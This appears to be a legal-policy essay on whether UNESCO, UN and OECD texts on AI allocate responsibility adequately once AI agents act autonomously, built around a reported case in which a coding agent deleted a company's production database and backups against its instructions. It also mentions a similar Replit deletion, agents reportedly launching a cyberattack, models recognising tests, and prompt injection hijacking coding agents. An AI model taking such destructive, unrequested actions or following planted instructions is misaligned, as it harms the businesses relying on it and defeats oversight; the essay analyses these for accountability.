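# Whether international legal texts can go on treating AI as a tool when AI systems act on their own

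## The question, the terms, and how to read a text for it

International texts on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how States, and through them companies and public bodies, should build, sell and use AI systems. The main ones are the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member States adopted in 2021; the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI since 2024; the definition of an AI system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) maintains; and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only treaty among them. All of them rest on the assumption that people make and use AI systems, so some person, company or State always answers for what a system does. "Tool framing" is wording that rests on this assumption and treats an AI system as an instrument of the people who make or use it, never as the one who acts or answers for what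 happens.

It was easy to assume that AI is a tool when a system produced a score or a paragraph and a person decided what to do with it. Many systems now also carry out the steps that follow.

### A deletion that nobody ordered

In late April 2026 PocketOS, a company that runs software for rental businesses, was using an AI coding agent for a routine task. In nine seconds the agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on, along with the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor that does not represent an official view. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent's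 instructions barred destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly requested them.

PocketOS's founder then asked the agent what had happened. Its reply, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, included the line "I ran a destructive action without being asked". The reply is poor evidence of why the agent did it, since a language model can give a fluent explanation whether or not it is correct. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data, so the lasting harm was smaller than it first looked.

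Four companies were involved in the deletion. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and so was the developer, the party that builds and trains the model an agent runs on. Cursor offered the coding agent and so was the deployer, the party that turns a model into a working agent, gives it permissions and offers or runs it. PocketOS was the user, the party that gives the agent its task. Railway held the database and the backups, and fits none of these roles. Each company made choices that contributed to the deletion or failed to stop it, but none chose the deletion itself. The question is whether the existing texts establish who is accountable in such a case, and what a drafter should write if they do not. The stakes go well beyond lost bookings. Fortune (2026) reported that later in 2026 OpenAI's agents launched a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

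### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that plans how to reach a goal and then carries out the plan by itself, using whatever tools it has. This definition comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations released the report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

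Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A model alone cannot delete anything, so engineers wrap it in ordinary software, called a scaffold, which gives it the goal, some standing instructions and a list of other programs it may call on. The model can then reply with a request to run a particular command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text so far, and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop continues until the task is done, the agent stops to ask something, or a person or a preset limit ends it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR always tests a model together with a scaffold that supplies tools and manages the loop.

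People choose which accounts and passwords the agent gets, whether it can only read a database or also write to it, and which commands need human approval. These permissions matter more to the law than the quality of the model does. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one with a loop and write access to a database has a great deal. They surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They argue that a poor definition shifts liability from those who control the risk to those who do not.

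I would be a mistake to follow them all the way, though.

They reject degrees of autonomy because a system either runs in a loop or does not. That is true of the architecture, but the freedom people give an agent inside the loop varies. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had replaced advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in.

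Some bodies reserve the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents that work together. The OECD does so in a February 2026 working paper, which Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026) quotes. Osmond and Jego think the distinction is mistaken. A single agent was enough to delete PocketOS's database, so "AI agent" and "agentic system" can be used as synonyms.

### How long agents work alone

Most turns in Claude Code are short. In Anthropic's data, the median turn, from the moment the agent starts work to the moment it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The change was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These are one company's figures for one product, and they are almost a year old.

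More recent runs go much further. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics, according to Anthropic's technical report. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that dozens of agents took part. Everyday work still involves more human steering. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

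A drafter will also come across METR's "time horizon", which measures how hard a task is by how long a human expert would need to do it. The figure is often described as the number of hours agents can now work alone, but METR warns against that reading. An agent typically finishes such a task several times faster than the expert would.

Rare cases matter for the law. Anthropic examined 998,481 instances of AI agents using other software and judged that 73% had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in one sample from one company. Both percentages are rough because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions and could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

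### Treaties and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement between States, governed by international law. A State that ratifies a treaty must carry it out, and is responsible to the other parties if it does not. Treaties rarely apply to companies directly. The State has to pass or adapt national law, so a business such as PocketOS would normally bring its claim under that law, in a national court.

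Soft law means international texts that guide States without binding them, such as recommendations and most General Assembly resolutions. A State that ignores one breaks no legal obligation, though it may have to explain itself to other governments. Legislators still borrow definitions from soft law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's. Courts sometimes consult soft law too, and if States come to follow one of its rules consistently because they believe the law requires it, the rule can become customary law, which binds States without a signature. Drafters of a non-binding definition should therefore expect it to appear in a statute one day, where a person's liability may depend on wording that was not debated when it was written.

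The UN panel's findings are neither treaty nor soft law. They are evidence for governments, with no authority to prescribe policy.

### Attribution, liability and accountability

"Responsibility" is a comfortable word in international texts because it can mean any of three things.

Attribution means legally treating an act as that of a particular person, company or State. Companies and States cannot physically act themselves, so the law needs rules on whose acts count as theirs. When an authorised manager signs a contract, for example, the company has signed it. The rules are far less settled for a harmful command that a model generated and no employee saw.

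Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or otherwise make it good. It often depends on fault, which means the claimant has to show that the other side failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for a bite however careful the keeper was, and the law does not have to treat the bite as the keeper's own act. Liability therefore does not always require attribution. Repairing a harm also does not prove liability, so the fact that Railway restored PocketOS's data does not show that it had a legal duty to do so.

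Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct and to bear consequences for it, which need not include compensation. For example, after an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a live database in July 2025, the chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called this "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation of test databases from live ones (Fortune, 2025). A public explanation and a safer product are useful, but they don't settle whether the company owes anybody money, and a text that promises "accountability" may require only responses of this kind.

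These distinctions bear on the UN panel's warning that agents can cause loss "without an identifiable human in the loop", and on its request for liability rules that take account of attribution and operational control. The quoted phrase can mislead. In the PocketOS case, no human was in the loop at the moment of deletion, yet every company involved was easy to identify. It is harder to decide which of them should be held liable, and on what ground.

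### Three things "tool" can mean

Calling an AI system a tool may be a claim about what it is, namely a thing that has no goals of its own and serves the goals people give it. Inria, the French research institute for digital science, defends the view that agentic AI "is a tool". Its paper also describes agents that reinterpret instructions, generate intermediate objectives and drift away from what the user wanted. The two passages are compatible up to a point. A satellite navigation system chooses the turnings but is still a tool, because it doesn't change the driver's destination. The comparison is weaker for an agent whose goal can shift as it works.

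The word may instead describe how people use the system, meaning that someone directs it, watches it and can stop it. Evidence can settle whether this is true, and the answer varies by deployment. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In this sense, "tool" fits most of what agents do today, but it fits worst on the most complex tasks, where the work is hardest to check.

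The word "tool" may instead stand for a rule that a person or a company is legally responsible for whatever the system does. Lawmakers can adopt such a rule even for a system that nobody supervises, just as they adopted one for animals, which have goals of their own. Because the rule makes no factual claim, evidence about autonomous agents cannot show that it is false. The evidence may still show that the rule is unfair, or that it makes a party liable for harm that party could not have prevented.

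Much of the argument over tool framing shifts between these meanings. In "The agent acted alone, so no human can be responsible", the premise is a fact about use and the conclusion is a rule about who is responsible, with nothing to connect them. "It is only a machine, so the user is responsible" has the same flaw. A hammer is only a tool, but if the head flies off, the injured person may have a claim against the manufacturer.

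Small choices of wording are enough to produce the slide. The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS attributes the harm to the "autonomous decision" of the agent. About seven weeks earlier, the monitor had recorded a similar case, in which a coding agent wiped two and a half years of data from a website during a server migration. That entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), links the harm to "the AI system's use and the lack of adequate safety measures". The first wording draws the reader's attention to the machine, and the second to the person who ran it. Both entries are machine-written and have no legal weight, but treaty drafters face the same choice of wording.

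International texts seldom use the word "tool" for an AI system. The OECD's definition uses "machine-based system", and in the UN panel's definition of an agent, the tools are the software that the agent uses, which is nearly the reverse of the older sense. A search for the word will therefore miss the framing, and a reader has to look at which parties carry duties, which verbs go with the system, and what a victim would have to prove. The EU's AI Act, for example, divides the relevant parties into a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it, and the verb "uses" conveys that the system is a tool. Osmond and Jego describe these as two rigid roles to which the Act assigns liability. Strictly, the Act gives them duties of compliance and leaves compensation mostly to other law, which is a good reason to distinguish "duty" from "liability".

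### Five questions for any text

A reader can find that structure by asking five questions. They apply to both treaty articles and preambles, and it helps to answer each from the words alone before judging whether the answer is a good one.

1. *What is the system, according to the text?* The definition usually settles this, and the list of outputs deserves as much attention as the noun. The OECD's list names predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The UN panel's description of AI systems adds "actions". A definition without that word may still cover an agent, since a decision can trigger an action, but its authors probably had in mind a system that hands its result to a person.

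2. *Where do its objectives come from?* A text may require that people set them, or it may leave their source open, as the OECD does with "explicit or implicit objectives". If only people can supply objectives, a goal that the agent formed halfway through a task has no place in the text, and a reader must treat it either as part of the user's goal or as a malfunction.

3. *Who is said to act?* The grammar shows it. If only persons and organisations develop, deploy and use, then the system never acts, however much it does. Passive verbs need a second look. "Decisions taken in the course of the life cycle" has no actor, and sometimes the drafters left the actor out because they could not agree on one.

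4. *Who answers?* The reader needs the party and also the kind of answering: attribution, liability or accountability. A clause that makes "all actors" responsible "according to their roles" names everyone and may commit no one. Many texts pass the matter to national law, and then the honest answer is that the text does not decide.

5. *What happens if nobody chose the act?* Here the wording meets the PocketOS case. Some clauses depend on intention, knowledge or foresight, and others on a position, such as having control of the system. Osmond and Jego hold that a developer cannot foresee the individual steps an agent will take. That may well be right, and yet anyone who gives an agent write access to a live database can foresee that it might delete something. A clause that looks for the person who chose the deletion will find nobody, and may leave what lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility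 gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame or liability. A clause that looks for whoever chose the permissions will usually find someone.

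## What the UNESCO recommendation and the General Assembly resolutions say

The broadest international text on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO (2021) adopted on 23 November 2021. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and its recommendations are soft law. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" to make this explicit, and the other governments agreed, although several thought it was already clear.

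Most of the recommendation's 141 paragraphs deal with matters such as privacy, gender, education and the environment. Paragraphs 2, 26, 35, 36, 42, 55 and 68 matter most to the question of who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. All seven have a counterpart in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which 24 independent experts wrote. Governments then discussed more than 300 amendments over 12 days of consultations. The rapporteur recorded the reasons for only some of the changes, so the effect of a change is often clearer than the reason for it.

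### What the system is, and whose aims it serves

Paragraph 2 of the Recommendation gives no single definition of AI, because any definition "would need to change over time". Instead, it describes AI systems as processing data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes reasoning, learning, planning or control. These systems work with varying degrees of autonomy and produce outcomes such as decisions "in material and virtual environments". Planning and control distinguish an agent from a program that produces a score, and a company's database is a virtual environment. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's data therefore falls within the Recommendation as it stands.

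The 2020 draft referred to "technological systems". Governments disagreed over whether AI systems are technological or socio-technological, that is, whether the people and organisations around the software are part of the system. They dropped the adjective to cover the broadest range of systems. The adopted wording therefore permits two readings of a case in which someone carelessly gives an agent access to a live database. The carelessness is a defect in the system if the people around the software are part of it, and a mistake in using a sound product if they are not.

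Other phrases in paragraph 2 describe AI as much more than an instrument. AI systems perform tasks "which previously only living beings could do", and in the long term they could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency". Elsewhere, governments toned down the draft, replacing the "behaviour" of algorithms or AI systems with "functioning" in what are now paragraphs 40, 52 and 68. As a result, the adopted text describes AI systems as planning and deciding in its opening paragraphs but refers only to their functioning in the clause on liability. The change fits paragraph 128, under which States should raise awareness of how people anthropomorphise AI, including through the words they use for it.

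The Recommendation does not address where a system's objectives come from. The closest provision is paragraph 26, under which people should justify their choice of an AI method by showing that it suits "a given legitimate aim". The aim belongs to whoever makes the choice. The draft applied this test only to the choice of method, but the adopted text also applies it to the choice to use AI at all, so a company should be able to explain why it gave a job to an agent. People make both choices before the agent starts, so the test does not cover a further goal that the agent adopts partway through, such as removing whatever blocks its task.

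### Who decides and who acts

In the UNESCO recommendation, an "AI actor" is any person or organisation involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life cycle, from research to disposal, including trade and financing. The term can mislead newcomers because it never refers to the AI itself. Programmers, companies and end-users are all AI actors, and an investor could be one too.

The verbs follow the same pattern. In paragraph 36, humans "resort to AI systems in decision-making and acting". Paragraph 42 covers "decisions and actions based in any way on an AI system", a phrase that leaves out who decides or acts. It fits a case where a bank employee reads a risk score and refuses a loan, since the refusal is a human decision based on the system. It fits the PocketOS deletion less well, because no person acted at that moment. The words "in any way" are probably wide enough to cover the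 deletion, but a defendant could still argue that it was an action by the system rather than a person's action based on it.

Governments considerably strengthened the rule on human control in paragraph 26. In the draft, "final human determination" applied only to life-and-death decisions. In the final text, it also applies to decisions whose effects "are understood" to be irreversible or hard to reverse. Wiping a production database and its backups would normally qualify. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If that is even roughly right, the rule would not stop agents from working.

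The weak point is the word "understood", because the text does not specify who must understand the effects, or when. A surgeon knows beforehand that an operation is irreversible, whereas an agent may decide on a deletion midway through a long run and carry it out in seconds. For a person to make the final decision, somebody must have worked out in advance which commands are dangerous and made the software wait for approval. Paragraph 26 is therefore most useful for agents when read as a rule about permissions, addressed to the companies that set them. A drafter who wants that reading should make it explicit, because otherwise an operator who never considered the effects can claim that nobody understood them.

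The most telling change of a single phrase is in paragraph 36. In the draft, humans sometimes "would have to rely" on AI systems for reasons of efficacy, which became "would choose to rely" in the adopted text. The draft wording allowed that reliance might be a necessity, and a person who had no alternative has some excuse. The adopted wording makes reliance a choice that a person can answer for, and so rules out the argument that no human could have done the work quickly enough.

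The new wording is also less accurate. "Humans" may collectively choose to rely on agents while a clerk whose employer has installed one has no say, and the paragraph does not distinguish the two cases. It also refers to ceding control "in limited contexts", which is hard to apply to an agent with free access to a company's accounts. Governments added a last sentence stating that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions that paragraph 26, on its face, does not.

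### Who answers

Under paragraph 35 of the UNESCO recommendation, governments should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for each stage of an AI system's life cycle can always be attributed "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". The draft began "It must always be possible", which a government could read as a general statement rather than a duty of its own. The adopted text weakens "must" to "should" but assigns the task to governments. The word "existing" excludes a new kind of legal person created for AI.

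A company may be responsible for training the model behind PocketOS's agent without being responsible for the deletion. Paragraph 42 of the UNESCO recommendation goes beyond responsibility for stages of the life cycle and says that ethical responsibility and liability for decisions and actions should "always ultimately" rest with AI actors, "corresponding to their role" in that cycle.

The draft stopped at "AI actors". Under that wording, a claimant could have claimed against any of the companies involved and left them to divide the liability. But end-users are also AI actors, so someone who typed an ordinary request might have been liable for a flaw in the model. The added words protect such people by tying liability to each actor's role. They also make the claimant's case harder, because the text doesn't list the roles or say how to divide liability among them. With an agent, the roles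 themselves are in dispute. The developer can reply that it supplied only a model, the deployer that the user granted the access, and the user that it followed the default settings, and all three may be right.

Under paragraph 55, States should ensure that harms "caused through AI systems" are investigated and redressed. The word "through" frames AI as a tool, because it implies that the harm starts with somebody else and passes through the system. The corresponding paragraph of UNESCO's draft covered only harms "to users". The final text omits those two words, so it also covers third parties, such as the rental businesses that depended on PocketOS's software but never used the agent. However, the draft described the State's task as a "duty of care", and governments weakened this to a "commitment". A duty of care is the foundation of a negligence claim in common-law countries, so a lawyer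 might one day have quoted the phrase against a government.

Paragraph 68 comes closest to an instruction to legislate. Member States should introduce liability frameworks, or clarify how existing ones apply, to ensure "the attribution of accountability" for the outcomes and functioning of AI systems. Governments inserted "where necessary", which lets a State conclude that its present law is good enough. That conclusion may be sound where product liability law already covers software. The phrase "attribution of accountability" is more troublesome, because a State could satisfy it by making companies explain themselves, without giving an injured person a right to compensation.

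Under the same paragraph, States should "take into account" that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not receive legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in their own name. This wording is unchanged from the draft. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded a strong consensus for keeping it and one comment to the contrary. Japan thought it important to keep the discussion open, because there was no international consensus and the question might become pertinent. The wording still leaves a little room for legal personality, since a legislator can take a principle into account and then depart from it.

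### If nobody chose the act

None of these paragraphs makes responsibility depend on intention, knowledge or foresight. Their key words, "always" and "ultimately", apply equally to harm that nobody chose. On paper, the UNESCO text has no responsibility gap, because governments declared that some person or organisation must answer. They left national law to decide which one, for what reason and how much it must pay. A claimant's lawyer can use the Recommendation to argue that someone must be liable, but it is little help in deciding between two defendants.

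The Recommendation describes AI systems that plan, decide and work with some autonomy, but it allocates responsibility as if they were tools. These positions can be consistent, since lawmakers can hold people responsible for AI systems without claiming that the systems are merely instruments, just as they hold people responsible for dangerous animals.

The rule against legal personality for AI is more secure than its justification. According to the rapporteur, governments kept the rule to uphold human oversight and determination. Paragraph 35 also links responsibility to oversight, moving from how to attribute responsibility to what human oversight "thus" means. But oversight depends partly on whether people can in fact follow and stop what an agent does. If they often can't, the rule needs another justification. Two reasonable ones, neither of which is in the Recommendation, are that companies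 that profit from agents should pay for the damage, and that only people and companies have money to compensate anyone.

### What the General Assembly added

The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states, adopted resolution 78/265 on civilian AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted the text, which presents safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that governments set for 2030. Resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 apply only to AI outside the military domain, so they do not cover an agent that acts for an army.

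In resolution 78/265, the Assembly listed qualities that a trustworthy AI system should have, such as being human-centric, reliable and explainable, but it did not define an AI system. In paragraph 5 it called on States, and where applicable on others, to stop using systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is the firmest passage in the resolution. Like the first part of UNESCO's paragraph 26, it concerns the choice to use a system.

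In paragraph 6, the Assembly encouraged States to promote human oversight of systems that make or support decisions affecting end-users. Unlike UNESCO's wording, this allows that a system can itself make a decision, but nothing else in the resolution depends on that difference. The Assembly's examples of oversight were the review of automated decisions, the option of a human decision instead, or effective redress and accountability for the people harmed. Because the examples are joined by "or", a State that never required anybody to check an agent's work, but compensated the people the agent harmed, could say that it had followed the paragraph. The Assembly did not specify who owes the redress.

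Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, is about helping poorer countries obtain the training, infrastructure and technology to develop and use AI. It treats AI mainly as a resource that countries have in unequal amounts. It contains very little about who is responsible when AI causes harm, which is outside its purpose.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the General Assembly's Pact for the Future. One of its aims, as quoted in the scientific panel's report for the United Nations, is "to ensure human oversight of technology". In paragraph 55 governments committed more specifically to promoting transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems. Resolution 79/325, of August 2025, established the panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it repeats the phrase from paragraph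 55 as a theme for the Dialogue.

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the formula became more settled but no more exact. None of the four texts mentions AI agents. They include "accountability" without specifying who is accountable. The word "robust" emphasizes "human oversight" but gives officials no test for whether a company has provided it. The Assembly's wording is easier to agree on than UNESCO's paragraphs, but it is also harder to apply.

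### What governments and experts said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Johnson's *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* reported that legal responsibility for harm was the central issue on the second day. The United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* is an automatic transcript of the session on human rights and accountability. It is not an official record, and some speakers used interpreters, so it is more reliable for their positions than for their exact words.

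David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN and a former justice minister, told the panel that civil liability exists in most legal systems and centres on human responsibility, and asked what happens when a machine makes the decision. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already warned that "responsibility can disappear into the system", increasingly so as agents spread through healthcare, finance and recruitment. Türk called for an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter a system or stop it. This goes much further than UNESCO's paragraph 35, which requires only that a lawyer can find a responsible person afterwards, because Türk wants that person in place and equipped for the job beforehand.

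Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister and AI researcher, gave the fullest account of why agents are difficult. She said that in a network of agents, each acts autonomously and no human is the source of the final decision. When something goes wrong, investigators cannot tell which agent made the mistake or when. She mentioned a Moroccan public platform that handles millions of administrative transactions a day. She proposed to "unfold" such a network into a causal graph, a map of which step led to which, and identify which rights apply at each point. She also wanted the law to require that operators document the chain of agents, that public services appoint an identifiable human in charge of questions that affect rights, and that people get redress at a pace that matches the speed of the systems.

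Parts of her argument treat identifying the agent that failed and compensating the victim as one task, but a drafter can separate them. Engineers need to know which agent failed so they can repair it, and companies need to know so they can settle accounts with one another, but the victim does not always need to know. If the law holds the public service liable for whatever its agents do, a citizen can claim from the service while the experts are still drawing the graph. Her appointed human raises a different worry, because an official who cannot follow millions of transactions may be blamed for things they do not control. Türk's list of conditions is a sensible answer to this, although "time" will be the hardest to provide.

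Other speakers were more concerned with evidence. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a centre for communication governance at the National Law University in Delhi, asked how an injured person can prove harm without access to the model. She suggested that the law might instead require companies to show the absence of harm. She also pointed out that companies and their supply chains cross borders, while laws are national. Sasha Luccioni, a scientist who studies AI's environmental costs, said that agents add more parts between the user and the underlying technology, so nobody knows where a failure began. Park, a vice-president of the Korean telecoms company KT, said that when agents from several companies work together, each company has its own definition of risk.

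The speakers were less specific about who should be liable. A judge of the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court said that responsibility lies with people and institutions, and that no public institution can justify a decision by saying that the system told it to. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, wanted responsibility to extend to those who design foundation models, deploy them and build them into products. Brazil's representative came closest to a liability rule. Brazil holds online platforms jointly responsible for content that others pay them to carry, and requires them to remedy harms they contribute to. The rule covers platforms, not agents, but it shows that a State can hold a company responsible for something it did not itself choose to say. Nobody in the session proposed legal personality for AI systems.

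The organisers also polled the audience on who should be responsible for what agents do. The most common answer was the company that develops the model, followed by the public authority that allowed the system and then the organisation that deploys it. The organisers did not announce vote counts, and people who attend a session on human rights are not a representative sample. The order is still interesting because UNESCO's phrase "corresponding to their role" contains no ranking, and because discussions of liability rarely mention the regulator that approved an agent.

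The most practical language on agents came from a parallel session. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, another automatic transcript, Costa Rica's co-chair described systems that "act on behalf of people or institutions" across several platforms. She said these would need a verifiable identity, permissions that other software can read, a record of who delegated what to them, and a reliable way to revoke the delegation. She cited Estonian work on identity and registries for agents that deal with the State. The word "delegation" departs slightly from the tool framing, because it implies that the system will have to make choices. The purpose is still conventional, since each link in the record leads back to a person or an institution.

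### Oversight built for static models

Much of the discussion in Geneva drew on a finding of the scientific panel, which had presented its report the day before. The panel concluded that existing institutions oversee static models and software with a human in the loop, and do not fit systems that act in the world. A regulator can test a static model before release and expect it to behave similarly in use, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and permissions it gets later and on the other agents it meets. Methods for testing the effects of these factors are underdeveloped. The panel added that models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result before release weaker evidence than it used to be.

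The panel's objection to "human oversight" as a legal phrase is an even bigger problem for the drafters of the UN texts. Nobody has yet turned the phrase into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person must intervene, what must be reversible and who is accountable. Adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The panel would assign people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, need ethical judgement or are hard to check automatically. Under UNESCO's paragraph 26, by contrast, a decision goes to a human because its effects are hard to undo. The two tests can give different results, so a careful clause would probably use both. Deleting a database is irreversible but may be routine, while a reply to a distressed customer needs judgement even though the company can apologise the next day.

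The panel also reported that attackers could hijack popular coding agents by planting instructions in documentation or code that the agents read. The highest success rate it found was 84%. Such attacks expose a gap in UNESCO's paragraph 42. The attacker is the obvious culprit, but may not be an "AI actor", because planting text in a document is not clearly a stage in the life cycle of any AI system. Liability would then fall on the companies and the user, according to their roles, unless national criminal or civil law applies to the attacker.

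The panel's finding applies to only part of the UNESCO text. Paragraph 51 takes the static approach, saying that AI actors should broadly test systems that could put human rights at risk before releasing them. But paragraph 52 says that States and businesses should monitor all phases of the life cycle, and paragraph 56 provides for renewed certification where necessary. Nighat Dad, the founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, argued in Geneva that a single assessment at launch is inadequate for agents, and that companies should repeat it whenever a system's capabilities change materially. The UNESCO text already permits this. The panel wrote that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. That is a fair assessment for monitoring, but there is less to apply on liability because the texts go no further than "role" and "accountability".

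### How governments can change these texts

The Recommendation contains no clause on its own revision. Its chapter on monitoring, paragraphs 131 to 134, covers how States evaluate their AI policies, not whether the text still fits the technology. This is odd, because the Recommendation declines to define AI on the grounds that the definition would have to change. UNESCO's General Conference can replace a recommendation, but the one on scientific researchers stood from 1974 until its replacement in 2017. The AI Recommendation took two years, from the mandate in November 2019 to adoption in November 2021. The Conference next meets in regular session in autumn 2027, so a revision begun there at the same pace would be adopted in late 2029.

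The open description in paragraph 2 already covers agents, so it does not need rewriting. The words that need clarifying are "corresponding to their role" in paragraph 42 and "understood" in paragraph 26. UNESCO could clarify both sooner through guidance to governments, for instance in its method for ethical impact assessments, than by reopening the negotiations.

The General Assembly can move faster because it meets every year and can adopt a new resolution at any session. A new resolution leaves the old one unchanged but usually recalls its text and builds on it, which is how "robust human oversight" passed from the Compact into resolution 79/325. This practice makes agreement easier, but it also tends to preserve imprecise phrases.

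The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, as Johnson reported, and governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens that September. The Dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text, but under resolution 79/325 the co-chairs also consult governments on common understandings that can feed into the review. In Geneva, Costa Rica's co-chair listed what governments should advance before New York, starting with shared terminology and including comparable risk classifications and incident reports that different countries can share. If governments can agree in May on what an AI agent is and what to call the companies behind it, the review will be the first scheduled opportunity to put those terms into an Assembly text.

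## The OECD definition and the texts that copied it

Governments that need a definition of an AI system usually borrow one, often from the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's definition is in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but States that sign up to it, whether or not they are OECD members, make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

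The OECD rewrote the definition in November 2023, and other bodies have changed it further in their own texts. In the 2019 version, an AI system worked towards human-defined objectives. The description that the UN scientific panel published in July 2026 omits objectives entirely. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that these changes obscure the people who build AI systems. Whether the new wording relieves anyone of responsibility depends on what a definition is for.

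### Four wordings side by side

Salvaggio compared four versions of the definition: the OECD's two, the one in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, and the panel's. They differ mainly in how they treat objectives, outputs and autonomy.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | systems "are designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
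| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | adds content | systems "vary in their levels" of it |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | same as the OECD's 2023 list | "designed to operate" with varying levels of it |
| United Nations panel, July 2026 | not mentioned | adds actions | "varying degrees" of it |

The OECD gives five reasons for the 2023 revision in the notes it publishes with the Recommendation. It wanted to clarify that objectives may be explicit or implicit, to emphasise that input may come from people or machines, and to cover generative AI, for which it added "content" to the list of outputs. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to match other international texts, and acknowledged that some systems continue to change after release. The general purpose was to keep the text technically accurate, and the OECD's explanatory memorandum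 on the new definition (2024) likewise refers to "technical soundness". None of the five reasons concerns who is responsible for a system or deals directly with the removal of "designed to operate".

The point about input matters more for agents than it probably seemed to in 2023. An agent's input includes the results of its own earlier commands, and sometimes instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The definition refers only to "the input it receives", so it covers an agent that acts on either kind.

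EU legislators completed the AI Act seven months after the OECD's revision. They explained in Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, that the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, for legal certainty and wide acceptance. They kept the OECD's new phrase about objectives but restored "designed to operate" from the 2019 version. They also made autonomy part of the definition itself, whereas the OECD text mentions it in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. Under the Act, therefore, a system with no autonomy at all is not an AI system.

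The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a low threshold for autonomy, excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system has enough autonomy if someone types in data and it produces a result that nobody specified exactly. A program that suggests a credit score passes the same test as an agent that works alone for days. Salvaggio reads "designed to operate" as making autonomy a design decision again. The Commission gives the phrase less weight and thinks it emphasises a system's ability to interact with its surroundings. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

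The Act's terms may not match those in other texts. In the deletion case, PocketOS would be the "deployer" under the Act and Cursor would be a "provider". The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

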